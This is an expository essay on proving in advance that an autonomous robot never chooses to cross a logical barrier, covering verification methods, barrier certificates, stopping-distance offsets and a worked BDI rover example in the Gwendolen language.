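# Proving in advance that an autonomous system never chooses to cross a barrier

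## Robots that decide for themselves, and checking their decisions in advance

An autonomous robot's software decides what the robot does next, without a person's instruction at each step. Engineers often propose such robots for places that would harm people. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste in steel drums. The rover drives between waypoints (positions on its map) and takes a radiation reading at each, so that operators can judge whether the drums are still sound. It must keep a given distance from the drums, and it should avoid areas of high radiation if it can.

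Before the rover starts work, a nuclear inspector visiting the store might ask whether it will ever decide to go too close to a drum. To answer such questions, the computer scientist Matt Luckcuck suggests in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2021) giving the robot a logical barrier, which is a limit in its software on where it may go, and proving in advance that the robot never chooses to cross it. A program "chooses" a waypoint, in a sense that doesn't imply a mind, when it issues the command that sends the rover there rather than another command available to it.

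The rover is hypothetical, but robots with similar jobs are coming into use. Hyundai and Kia have delivered a four-wheeled robot called MobED to South Korea's radioactive waste agency (World Nuclear News, *First delivery for industrial use of Korean robot*, 2026). In a demonstration project, it will patrol a support building at the country's only disposal site for low- and intermediate-level waste, looking for cracks in the walls and for harmful gases. Britain will also need a lot of this kind of inspection. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) reports that the national decommissioning authority plans to dismantle 17 old nuclear sites, one of which, Sellafield, holds about 85% of the country's nuclear waste. The inspector's question matters commercially as well as morally, because the industry still makes little use of AI. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck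 and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty of showing that AI is safe for a specific operation.

### Perception, decisions and motor control

Designers usually divide the software of an autonomous robot into three parts. Perception software turns raw signals from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors into usable information. The decision component uses that information to select the robot's next action. Motor control then turns the decision into wheel speeds and steering angles.

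In the waste store, the components divide the work roughly as follows. The rover is driving from Waypoint A to Waypoint B when its perception software reports an obstacle ahead. The decision component has a rule against colliding with obstacles, so it drops the trip to B and picks Waypoint C. Motor control then drives the rover to C. Of these steps, only the switch from B to C is an executive decision, meaning a high-level choice of what the system does next. Executive decisions also include the order in which the rover carries out its tasks, but not how hard to turn the left wheels.

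Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, make the same distinction for a pilotless aircraft. Once the high-level program has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there on its own. The program steps in again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens, such as a fault.

Real designs can be divided into smaller parts. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes an inspection rover that travels over a grid map looking for hot spots.

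The rover in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* has one component that detects obstacles and another that finds grid squares that are hotter than expected. A goal-reasoning program picks the hottest square as the next destination, unless the battery monitor indicates that the rover needs to recharge. A planner then computes several obstacle-free routes, a second reasoning program selects the shortest, and an interface passes the moves to the hardware. The two reasoning programs therefore make the executive decisions about where to go and which route to take. The planner also affects the outcome, because the second program can choose only from the routes the planner computes.

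The division matters because each part needs a different kind of check. Fisher and colleagues would test the hardware in real surroundings, and would analyse the control software mathematically and try it out in simulation. They keep logical proof for the decision component because its inputs are simpler. Motor control deals with speeds and positions that vary continuously, so the number of possible situations is enormous and perhaps infinite. A decision component seldom works with exact measurements and usually receives yes-or-no information, such as whether the battery is low.

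The robot that Benjumea and colleagues built shows how drastic this simplification can be. Its laser scanner produces a stream of distances, and a small piece of software finds the smallest. If that falls below 5 centimetres, the software sends only "too close" to a component that can stop the robot. That component never handles distances, and its few possible situations are easy to check one by one. But a proof about the component covers only what happens after the report arrives. Whether the report is true has to be checked separately, and combining the two kinds of evidence is hard, as Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* for robots whose parts have each been checked in a different way.

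### Symbolic and learned AI

Symbolic AI works with explicit statements and rules. For example, a rule might send a rover to Waypoint C if there is an obstacle on the way to Waypoint B. The program compares its statements about its surroundings with the rules and acts on the rule that fits. Both people and other programs can read the rules, which makes it feasible to prove things about them. However, somebody has to write them all, and Luckcuck concedes that this takes effort and that some problems are very hard to put into rules. Recognising a rusty drum in a photograph is one such problem.

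Learned AI, which much of this literature calls "sub-symbolic", avoids that difficulty by fitting a program to data or to a reward. To train a neural network to recognise rusty drums, developers collect many labelled photographs of drums and adjust the numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels. They can also train a network to choose actions by rewarding the ones that turn out well. Both methods produce a large set of numbers with no readable rules. Developers can run the network on any given input and see the result, but establishing what it will do on every input is much harder. Checking even a modest requirement, such as that two images that look identical to a person get the same label, takes specialised techniques.

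Many robots will need both symbolic and learned methods. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between them as a compromise, because symbolic methods are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned methods typically scale better to large problems. Attempts to combine the two, they add, still have reliability problems. Luckcuck would use symbolic AI for high-level decisions and planning in safety-critical systems, and confine learned AI to jobs that suit it better, such as vision. The case against letting a learned method make the executive decisions is more contestable than this division suggests, and needs to be examined separately.

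### Checks before use and checks during use

Developers could answer the inspector by physically testing the rover, but early in development the robot may endanger the people testing it, and each test takes time to set up. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, which works better than one might expect. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of a robot that showed 33 bugs in a field test. The researchers could reproduce all but one of them in a simulation that only roughly copied the real surroundings.

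Still, a test covers only the situations that someone thought to try. The architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues propose for the waste-store rover, which had not yet been implemented when they described it, would let the inspector ask why the rover can't go to a particular Waypoint X that lies too close to a drum. The software would run the decision component on that instruction without moving the wheels, and report the rule that prevents the move. This is useful, but it checks only one instruction in one situation. A decision component that receives twenty independent yes-or-no reports can face 2<sup>20</sup> combinations of them, more than a million, at a single moment, and the order in which reports arrive may also matter. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey of the field, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) judged testing and simulation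 insufficient on their own to ensure that such robots behave correctly.

In static verification, a verifier examines the program itself, or a mathematical model of it, over all the behaviours it allows before the robot is put to use. The verifier may be a tool that automatically searches every state the program can reach, a technique called model checking, or a person constructing a logical proof with a computer's help. If some sequence of events leads the program to break the rule, a model checker can return that sequence to show the developers what went wrong. If there is no such sequence, they have a guarantee that no amount of testing could give them. The guarantee applies only to the program and the rule as the developers wrote them down, under their assumptions about the surroundings. If any of these is wrong, the proof can be valid and the robot may still break the intended rule.

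Dynamic verification happens while the robot runs. A separate program, the monitor, compares what the robot does with a written specification. The simplest monitors record a violation or alert a person. Others block or replace a command that would break the rule, which is called runtime enforcement. Unlike static verification, a monitor can detect when the real world differs from the designers' model. But it uses memory and computing time, and it can prevent a violation only if it can intercept the dangerous command.

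Luckcuck compares the two kinds of check to a driving licence. A new driver must pass a test before driving alone. Developers could express the test's requirements in logic and check statically that a driverless car never chooses to disobey them, except where a human driver would be expected to. Checks on the road could then show whether the car still meets the standard, and an authority could revoke its "licence" if it does not.

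### Luckcuck's two recipes

In Luckcuck's paper, subtitled *Five Recipes for Formal Verification*, a recipe is a general method for verifying one part or aspect of an autonomous system. The proposal about barriers combines the first and fifth recipes.

According to the first, "rational, symbolic AI components" should make the executive decisions, so that developers can verify the choices. Luckcuck's example is the BDI agent, a program that picks among written plans according to its beliefs, desires and intentions. Luckcuck also sees autonomy as an opportunity, because developers can come close to checking every decision that a program with readable rules might make, which nobody can do for a human worker. Luckcuck thinks it would be a waste not to use this opportunity.

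The fifth recipe adds the logical barrier. Luckcuck intends it to work alongside a physical barrier where there is one, so that the software stops the robot before it reaches the wall, and the wall remains in case the software fails. Developers can build the logical barrier in two ways. The first is runtime enforcement, in which a monitor overrides any command that would take the robot across the barrier. This works with any kind of AI, as long as the monitor can observe and change the robot's behaviour. The second is to put the barrier inside the decision component, which must then be symbolic, or at least open to inspection. Developers can then verify that "the system never chooses to move past the logical barrier".

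For the rover, the barrier would be a line around each drum at the required distance. Under runtime enforcement, the decision component might well select Waypoint X, and the monitor would then discard the command. With the barrier inside the decision component, its rules would exclude Waypoint X, and a proof would show that no sequence of sensor reports can lead the program to select it.

The second method shows only that a robot never chooses to cross the barrier. The robot could still cross by accident, so Luckcuck recommends using both methods together. The paper also warns that the first method's checks assume that the sensors are working correctly. It does not rule out learned AI, and suggests that checks at run time may be useful instead where opaque methods make the decisions.

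This position paper argues for a way of working and reports no new results. Luckcuck posted it in December 2020, revised it in July 2021, and published it in the *Journal of Risk and Reliability* in 2023. The recipes come from the earlier survey and from experience on a British research project on robots for the nuclear industry. The first recipe has a fairly direct precedent, since other researchers had already checked a program for flying a pilotless aircraft against some of the UK's Rules of the Air. The fifth has less support. Luckcuck cites related work on keeping vehicles apart and keeping robots within set areas, but spends only three sentences on building a barrier into the decision component and gives no worked example or experiment. The conclusion lists implementing the recipes as future work.

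The proposal therefore has to rely on evidence from elsewhere. How well that evidence supports it depends on how one can prove that a program will never choose to cross a barrier, and on how far such a proof can assure an inspector that the rover itself, and not just its software, will stay away from the drums.

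## What a logical barrier is

Luckcuck defines a logical barrier narrowly as "a software restriction on the area in the operating environment" that a robot can move to, and broadly as a restriction on any choice that is open to the system but that safety, ethics or the law rules out. The broad definition covers only decisions the system can make, so a rover without a gripper needs no barrier against lifting drums, but it may need one against driving into them.

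A proof about a barrier requires an exact statement of what the barrier forbids. In the narrow sense, a barrier is a set of forbidden positions, such as every point on the floor less than a metre from a drum. In the broad sense, it is a set of pairs, each made up of a situation and an action the system must not take in it. The situation has to be included because few actions are wrong everywhere. For example, driving forward two metres is harmless in an empty aisle but not when a drum is one metre ahead.

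Whether the rover issues a forbidden command depends on its software and the reports it receives, but whether it enters a forbidden position also depends on its wheels, its brakes and the floor. Developers can turn a forbidden area into a set of forbidden commands by predicting where each command will take the rover in each situation and ruling out those that would take it into the area. If the decision component never issues a forbidden command, the rover never chooses to cross the barrier. It stays out of the area only if the predictions are also right and nothing else moves it.

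### Why the barrier sits inside a physical one

Luckcuck's example of a physical barrier is a fence around a robotic arm. The logical barrier is then the "penultimate line of defence", and the fence is the last. A logical barrier could also help where a physical one is desirable but impossible to build, or give developers enough confidence to start field tests.

A site with a working fence may not need the software as well. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, compare two ways to prevent collisions for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond. One is a ring of "cat's whiskers" around the robot, which cut the power to the propellers when they touch something. The other is a rule-based control system that steers or backs away from a likely collision. Anderson and Dennis think the whiskers could be used today, because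 the failure rate of such a simple device is easy to estimate, whereas the tools for verifying the rule-based system are still academic software. They also think a site is unlikely to need both, at least in their example, where they put the radiation dose from a collision below 2 millisieverts.

However, the whiskers can't steer. Anderson and Dennis also warn that if such a guard operates too often, its parts will wear out, or the operator may start to ignore or disable it. This is probably the best argument for adding a logical barrier, so that the robot rarely triggers the guard.

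Luckcuck would let the logical barrier coincide with the physical one or sit slightly inside it, so that the robot has room to slow down. The size of this offset should depend on things like the robot's maximum speed. For a rover driving straight at a rail, it is easy to work out. Assume that the rover travels at v = 0.5 metres per second, that its brakes engage t = 0.2 seconds after it reaches the logical barrier, and that they slow it by a = 1 metre per second every second. Before the brakes engage, the rover covers v·t = 0.1 metres. It then takes half a second to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and covers another v²/(2a) = 0.125 metres. The offset must therefore be at least

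v·t + v²/(2a) = 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 metres.

If the rover's estimate of its own position can be wrong by 0.1 metres, it may already be that far past the logical barrier when the software registers the crossing, so the offset grows to 0.325 metres. The offset also depends heavily on speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 1 metre per second, the same rover would need an offset of 0.7 metres even with a perfect position estimate.

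*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses a theorem prover to show that a robot that keeps a distance of this kind never hits a stationary obstacle. The model covers both the robot's control decisions and its continuous motion. It also allows for a robot that is still speeding up when it should be braking. If the rover could accelerate at 1 metre per second squared during the 0.2-second delay, it would need 0.365 metres instead of 0.225. The model treats the robot as a point, so engineers whose software tracks the centre of the rover must add the distance from the centre to the front bumper.

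Benjumea and colleagues programmed a robot to stop within 5 centimetres of an obstacle. With the reaction time and braking assumed here, that distance would be enough to avoid a collision only at speeds below about 0.17 metres per second, although the real robot may react faster or brake harder.

In this calculation, the rover crosses the logical barrier because it starts braking only when it reaches that barrier. The offset keeps the rover from hitting the rail. If the rover must not cross the logical barrier either, it has to start braking earlier.

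### Geofences, penalties and barrier certificates

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle must stay inside. It is a logical barrier in the narrow sense, and Luckcuck cites geofencing as a precedent. But it restricts only where the vehicle goes, while a logical barrier in the broad sense can restrict any decision.

Obstacle avoidance usually responds to objects that the sensors detect, whereas a logical barrier can run across bare floor. But some avoidance routines contain something very like a barrier. The dynamic window algorithm, which Mitsch and colleagues analysed, first discards every combination of speed and turning that would not let the robot stop before the nearest obstacle. It then chooses the remaining combination that makes the best progress towards the goal, so the robot can't select a discarded combination however much progress it would make.

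With artificial potential fields, a robot follows the sum of an attraction toward the goal and a repulsion from obstacles. Singletary (2022), in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, notes that these fields often work well in practice but depend heavily on tuning and offer no formal guarantee of safety.

A penalty in a reward function has a similar weakness, because how strongly it discourages crossing depends on everything else in the reward. Suppose developers train a rover with a penalty of 10 points for crossing the barrier, and a shortcut across it saves time worth 12 points. The rover scores best by crossing. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points makes this shortcut score worse than going around. But if another shortcut saves the same time and leads across the barrier only once in 200 trips, the penalty averages 5 points per trip, so the rover still scores better on average by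 taking that shortcut.

The term "barrier certificate" comes from a related practice. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace it to optimisation, where mathematicians add "barrier functions" to a cost to keep solutions out of undesirable regions. A barrier certificate, however, is a means of proof. It is a function B that gives a number for every state x of a moving system, and *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) sets out three conditions for it:

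1. B(x) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
2. B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, the value of B is falling as the system moves.

For the system to reach an unsafe state, B would have to go from zero or below to a positive number. Since the motion is continuous, B would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) gives essentially this explanation.

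For example, suppose a rover is x metres along an aisle and its controller sets its velocity to 0.25 × (2 − x) metres per second, so it slows down as it approaches the 2-metre mark. It may start anywhere between 0 and 1 metre, and every position from 3 metres on is unsafe. The function B(x) = x − 2.5 is a barrier certificate. It is at most −1.5 where the rover starts and at least 0.5 where it is unsafe. At 2.5 metres, where B is zero, the velocity is −0.125 metres per second, so the rover would be moving backwards and B would be falling. The rover therefore never reaches the 3-metre mark, provided it moves as the equation describes.

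Such a proof covers every moment of the motion, including those between decisions, though some versions cover only a limited period, as in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025). But a certificate proves nothing about choices, and even a system that makes no decisions can have one. Luckcuck calls logical barriers similar "in intent" to this work, which seems right because a logical barrier is a restriction and a barrier certificate is evidence that a system's motion stays within a restriction.

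Failing to find a certificate does not show that a system is unsafe, as *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out. According to *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), a system that moves in discrete steps is safe if and only if a certificate exists. These statements are compatible because a certificate may exist but be too complicated for a particular search to find.

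A control barrier function applies to a system whose commands have not yet been chosen. Ames and colleagues use a function h that is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. In every state, some available command must keep h from falling faster than a limit, which shrinks to zero as h does. If h is the rover's distance from the barrier and the limit is 0.5 × h per second, the rover may approach at 0.5 metres per second from a metre away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from 20 centimetres away. A filter can then change each incoming command as little as possible so that h falls no faster than the limit. Control barrier functions therefore belong with runtime enforcement, alongside runtime shields, which replace unsafe commands.

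Singletary tested a filter based on this idea on a racing drone with a human pilot. As the drone got closer to a virtual wall, the filter passed more control to a backup program. In four runs, the drone was told to approach the wall several times and never left the permitted area. A filter like this can keep a vehicle from crossing a barrier even when whoever is in command chooses to cross it.

### Hard cases

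Suppose the rover is at Waypoint A and heading for Waypoint B, four metres down a straight aisle, with a drum halfway between them. Both waypoints are well outside the forbidden area, but the straight line between them runs through it. If the barrier forbids only destinations, developers can correctly prove that the rover never selects a forbidden one, and the rover will still drive across the barrier. They need to write down the route between each pair of waypoints, forbid journeys as well as places, and say which component picks the route. When Benjumea and colleagues tested their robot in simulation, it came too close to walls and objects so often that they had to adjust the standard route planner to keep its paths out of unsafe regions. Even then, their safety component had to stop the robot several times.

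Mitsch and colleagues simplify the problem by having the robot drive in straight lines and stop at each waypoint before it turns. The robot stops somewhere in a region around the waypoint. This region has to be longer than the robot's stopping distance, which is 0.225 metres for the rover above. Developers therefore have to keep the whole region outside the barrier, not just the waypoint.

A barrier may also move with a person. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that work alongside people, already requires a moving separation distance. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, list its parts, including the distance the person covers while the system reacts, the robot's stopping distance, and allowances for errors in both positions. If no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers must assume 1.6 metres per second when the person is more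 than half a metre away and 2 metres per second when they are closer. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* explains that the required distance changes constantly because it depends on the speed and direction of both the person and the robot.

The rover needs 0.7 seconds to react and stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres. Adding the rover's own 0.225 metres and the 0.1-metre position error gives 1.445 metres, more than four times the offset from a fixed rail. Even with this offset, a person can walk right up to a stationary rover, and because the barrier moves with the person, the rover ends up on the wrong side without having chosen to cross. Mitsch and colleagues call a robot "passively safe" if it is always at a standstill when a collision happens, and their stricter standard also requires it to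 leave others enough room to stop. Developers have to write down which standard applies, how fast people may move, and how late a report of a person may arrive.

Some rules ought to give way in an emergency. Suppose the rover has stopped in a doorway during a fire and can clear the way for people only by moving too close to a drum. Luckcuck would excuse a driverless car from a rule that a human driver would be expected to break, but a program can't apply that exception until someone lists the situations it covers. The rover's developers would have to specify which reports count as an emergency, which rules then give way, and what to do if every available action breaks a rule. Luckcuck cites a BDI system whose developers checked that it picks the least bad option in such situations. Once the rover's developers add the exception, they can prove only that the rover never chooses to cross the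 barrier unless it has received an emergency report, so a false alarm is enough to permit a crossing. They also can't assume that stopping is always safe, because a robot may stop next to a hazard, as Benjumea and colleagues point out.

The map may also put the barrier in the wrong place. If a worker moves a drum half a metre and nobody updates the map, the decision component will keep avoiding the drum's old position. The proof is still valid for the map, but the drum may now be in the rover's way. An offset that allows for a 0.1-metre error doesn't cover a half-metre move. Developers need to write down how accurate they assume the map to be and who has to update it, and they need evidence for both from outside the proof.

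They can instead define the barrier by the measured distance to the drum. In a laboratory test, Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles away from their mapped positions. The robot still stopped every time it detected one within the safety distance, because its stop rule uses laser readings instead of the map. But a laser scanner can't detect a boundary that no physical object marks, such as the edge of a high-radiation area.

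Finally, a barrier does not have to concern the robot's position. Luckcuck gives the example of a laser cutter that may be active only when it points towards a safe cutting zone. Developers must forbid the "on" command whenever the laser points elsewhere, and also forbid any movement that would take the beam out of the zone while the laser is on. Without the second rule, a robotic arm could switch the laser on while it points at the zone and then swing it away. Developers also have to define "points towards", including how large an error in the angle is acceptable and how old the reading may be. They need an offset too, this time as an angle. If the arm turns at 10 degrees per second and the laser takes 0.2 seconds to shut off, the beam sweeps through another 2 degrees after the command to stop cutting.

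## How a symbolic decision component chooses a move

Proving that a program never issues a forbidden command requires knowing how it chooses its commands. Luckcuck's example of a suitable program, the BDI agent, is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. Programmers have built such agents since Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System of 1987, as Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues recount in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020).

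*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Each belief is a statement in the program's memory, such as at(2) for "the rover is in square 2". Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals that the program is actively pursuing. The program stores each intention with its remaining steps. In most BDI systems, these steps come from plans that people wrote in advance, according to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025).

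### Plans in Gwendolen

Muller and Dennis (2008), in *Gwendolen*, presented a BDI language of that name, which they developed to test a toolkit for model-checking agent programs. A Gwendolen plan has three parts:

trigger : {guard} ← body

The trigger is the event that the plan responds to, usually a new goal or a new belief. The guard lists conditions that must hold before the program can use the plan. The body is a sequence of steps, each of which may be a change to the beliefs, a further goal, or an action such as driving.

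Dennis (2024), in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, teaches the language with a robot that searches a grid for rubble. One of its plans is:

+!holding(rubble) [achieve] : {B possible_rubble(X, Y), ~B no_rubble(X, Y)} ← move_to(X, Y)

"+!" means the program has taken on a goal, "B" means it has a certain belief, and "~" means "not". X and Y stand for numbers that the program fills in from its beliefs. In English, the plan reads: "If the goal is to hold some rubble, and some square may contain rubble and isn't recorded as empty, move to that square." The robot starts with three candidate squares, only one of which contains rubble, and this plan sends it to them one by one. The label "achieve" makes the program keep looking for a plan until it has the belief that it is holding rubble. With the label "perform", it would carry out a plan once and drop the goal.

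The condition "~B no_rubble(X, Y)" requires only that a belief is absent, so it holds if the program has no record either way. This is convenient for a search but calls for some care in a safety rule. A guard that requires "~B obstacle_ahead" holds when the path is clear, but also when the sensor has failed and sends nothing.

### The reasoning cycle

A BDI agent repeats the same few steps for as long as it runs:

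1. It takes in the current percepts, which are discrete reports from the sensing software, such as "obstacle ahead".
2. It updates its beliefs, adding a statement for each new percept and deleting those whose percepts have stopped.
3. It finds the plans whose trigger matches the goal or event it is dealing with and whose guard follows from its beliefs.
4. It selects one of them.
5. It carries out the next step of that plan.

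Other BDI languages match plans similarly. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gives the same two conditions for a robot programmed in Jason. Languages can differ in how they select a plan when several apply. By default, Gwendolen selects the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them (Dennis, 2017, *Gwendolen Semantics*), so the order of the plans can matter as much as their guards.

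The full Gwendolen cycle has six stages, because an agent may also receive messages and may have several intentions at once. On each pass, the agent picks one intention and carries out one step of it. As a result, plans that are sensible on their own can combine to produce behaviour that is hard to predict from reading them separately. In an example from Dennis's manual, a robot has one plan for lifting rubble, which begins by switching on its warning lights, and another for retreating to square (0, 0) when an alarm sounds. The robot finds rubble in square (0, 2) and switches on the lights. The alarm sounds, and the robot drives to (0, 0). It then carries out the next step of the first plan and tries to lift the rubble, which is now two squares away. "Locking" the first intention prevents this by making the agent finish it before turning to another.

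Beliefs can also lag behind percepts. In standard Gwendolen, a new percept only creates an intention to update the beliefs, and a later pass carries out the update. Another robot in the manual has just picked up the last piece of rubble but doesn't yet believe it is holding anything, so it finds no plan that fits its outdated beliefs. The manual's first solution is to add an action that does nothing, which leaves time for the update. EASS, a variant of Gwendolen for controlling physical systems, updates the beliefs directly.

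### A rover in a corridor

This example is small enough to check completely and helps show what a proof involves. A corridor leads to a row of waste drums, and the rover's map divides the corridor into four squares, numbered 0 to 3. Square 3 is an empty strip in front of the drums, and the logical barrier runs between squares 2 and 3. The rover starts in square 0. It can move one square forward, move one square back, or wait.

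Before each move, the perception software sends the decision component two yes-or-no reports, one on whether there is an obstacle ahead and one on whether there is an obstacle behind. The decision component receives no report of the rover's position. It starts with the belief at(0) and updates this belief itself after each move.

The programmer thinks about traffic first. People and other vehicles use the corridor too, so if something comes up behind the rover and the way ahead is clear, the rover should move on and make room. If there is an obstacle ahead, it should wait, whatever is behind it. That leaves the ordinary patrol, with nothing in the way on either side. Now the programmer has to decide where the rover should go, and so turns to the barrier. If the next square is permitted, the rover drives on, and otherwise it goes back. In slightly simplified Gwendolen, the program looks like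 this:

```
next_permitted :- at(0);
next_permitted :- at(1);

Plan 1   +!patrol : {B behind, ~B ahead} ← forward
Plan 2   +!patrol : {B ahead} ← wait
Plan 3   +!patrol : {~B behind, ~B ahead, B next_permitted} ← forward
Plan 4   +!patrol : {~B behind, ~B ahead, ~B next_permitted} ← back
```

The first two lines are reasoning rules, in which ":-" means "if". They let the program infer that the next square is permitted when the rover is in square 0 or square 1. The program never records the goal "patrol" as achieved, so it selects a plan again after every move. "Forward" and "back" each stand for a drive command followed by an update to the position belief. Gwendolen would spread the command and the update over several passes of its cycle, but the example treats them as one step. The example also assumes that both reports are already among the program's beliefs when it selects a plan.

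Exactly one guard holds in every situation, so the order of these plans makes no difference. A short run might go as follows:

| Step | Square | Obstacle ahead? | Obstacle behind? | Plan | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | yes | 1 | forward to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | no | 2 | wait |
| 3 | 1 | no | no | 3 | forward to 2 |
| 4 | 2 | no | no | 4 | back to 1 |

In this run, the rover uses every plan once. It makes room for whatever is behind it, waits for an obstacle to clear, drives on, and turns back at the barrier. If the corridor stays empty, the rover will shuttle between squares 1 and 2 forever, because none of its beliefs records which way it was going. This is a flaw in the patrol but doesn't make the rover cross the barrier. A model checker can determine whether the rover stays out of square 3 under every other sequence of reports.

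### What it means for a program to be inspectable

Luckcuck requires the decision component to be open to inspection. In practice, this means people can find the rule behind any choice it made, list all the inputs that could affect its choices, and ask why it would not make a particular choice.

In the corridor, it is easy to find the rule behind a move. The rover moved back at step 4 because it was in square 2 with no obstacles reported, and only Plan 4 has a guard that matches those conditions. Engineers used to ask mainly what a system does and when. Dennis and Fisher argue in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* that autonomy adds a new key question: "why does the system choose to do this?"

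Software can answer such questions automatically. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that fetches coffee. It can get free coffee of low quality from the kitchen, better coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. Asked why, the software gives six reasons:

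- the goal was kitchen coffee;
- the agent had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- the agent's own card ranks above a borrowed one;
- kitchen coffee ranks above shop coffee.

But people often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. If they ask why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two of the reasons are relevant: it had its own card, and its own card ranks higher than a colleague's.

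It's less clear that these explanations help the people who receive them. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter, contrastive answers and that these answers increased their trust in the system. But giving an explanation at all had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. This weakens the argument that readable rules will make users trust a robot. The findings matter less to an inspector, who wants to check whether the rules are right and can put up with a tedious answer.

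Listing the inputs is even more useful for a proof. The guards in the corridor program use only two reports, which can arrive in four combinations. Combined with four possible beliefs about the rover's position, these give 16 situations to check. The list is complete because a report that no trigger, guard or reasoning rule uses can't affect which plan the program selects. A program that chose its moves directly from camera images would have a finite number of possible inputs, but too many to check.

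### Asking why the rover can't go somewhere

The inspector's question about Waypoint X concerns a move the rover has not made. To answer it, Luckcuck and colleagues, in a paper dated 2022 and posted in 2026, describe an architecture that pairs the BDI agent with a component called the Explainer. All the system's information goes to these two. The Explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and the plan each event triggered. If an operator asks why the rover went to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B, the Explainer only has to look up what happened.

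There is no such record for Waypoint X, so the Explainer has to find the plan that matches the request and do a dry run of the agent's reasoning on it. Developers would probably have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle to allow this. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest using the feature in simulation, with a query for each safety property, before anyone connects the software to a robot.

Suppose the rover is in square 2 of the corridor, there are no obstacles, and the inspector asks, "Why can't you go to square 3?" The Explainer matches the request to Plan 3, the plan for driving on through an empty corridor. It finds that one condition in the plan's guard fails and reports that square 3 is not a permitted square.

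The answer is correct, but the dry run examined only one plan, for one position and one pair of reports. A proof that the rover never chooses to enter square 3 has to cover every plan that could take it there and every situation in which the program could select that plan. With only 16 situations, an inspector could check them all by hand, which would amount to a proof. For a component that receives many more reports, a program has to do the search.

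### Other readable forms

People can read decision rules written in the agent language GOAL, as they can BDI plans. GOAL also works with beliefs and goals, but it derives its decisions by logic while it runs instead of looking them up in a list of plans. Yang and Holvoet (2022) chose GOAL for this reason in *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*. They wrote a translator that turns a GOAL program into a model that existing model checkers can search, and tried it on two of GOAL's standard example programs. They later developed a related specification language, vGOAL, which has since run on real robots.

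GOAL also attaches explicit conditions to each action, so a programmer could state the barrier once, as a condition for moving forward, and it would apply whatever the reason for the move. In the corridor program, the barrier is instead part of the guards of individual plans.

Cognitive architectures are general frameworks for building programs that reason somewhat as people do. In one of them, Soar, rules propose operations, and the program picks one and applies it. Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, built three small models in Soar and in another architecture, ACT-R. The simplest is an agent that eats when hungry, drinks when thirsty, and eats first if both. They translated the models by hand into the language of a model checker and found this tedious and error-prone, but they did not run an automated verification.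 They also cite work from 2025 in which a program translated a Soar agent automatically and a model checker then checked the agent's safety properties.

To keep the translation simple, Ganeriwala and colleagues left out random memory retrieval in ACT-R and "chunking" in Soar, which adds new rules as the program gains experience. A proof that a system never chooses to cross a barrier doesn't cover rules added after the proof, even if those rules are readable. Developers would have to switch off this kind of learning after the proof, or repeat the proof whenever the rules change.

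Behaviour trees, which spread from video games to robotics, are probably easier to read than any of these. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, and the program works through them from the root many times a second. At each branching point it runs the branches in order, stopping at some points when a branch succeeds and at others when one fails. The corridor program would have four branches, each with the conditions from one plan followed by that plan's move.

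### What the rules cost

In all these forms, somebody has to write the rules, and mistakes are easy to make. According to the Gwendolen manual, if a programmer deletes a single comma from a guard, the software reports an error but still runs the program, without the plan that contained the mistake. If no other plan fits the goal, the program prints a warning and keeps looking for one indefinitely, so the rover in the corridor would stand still. Developers will probably notice a missing plan quickly, since the robot stops doing its job. A missing condition is harder to notice because the robot keeps working and behaves differently only in the situations that the condition should have excluded.

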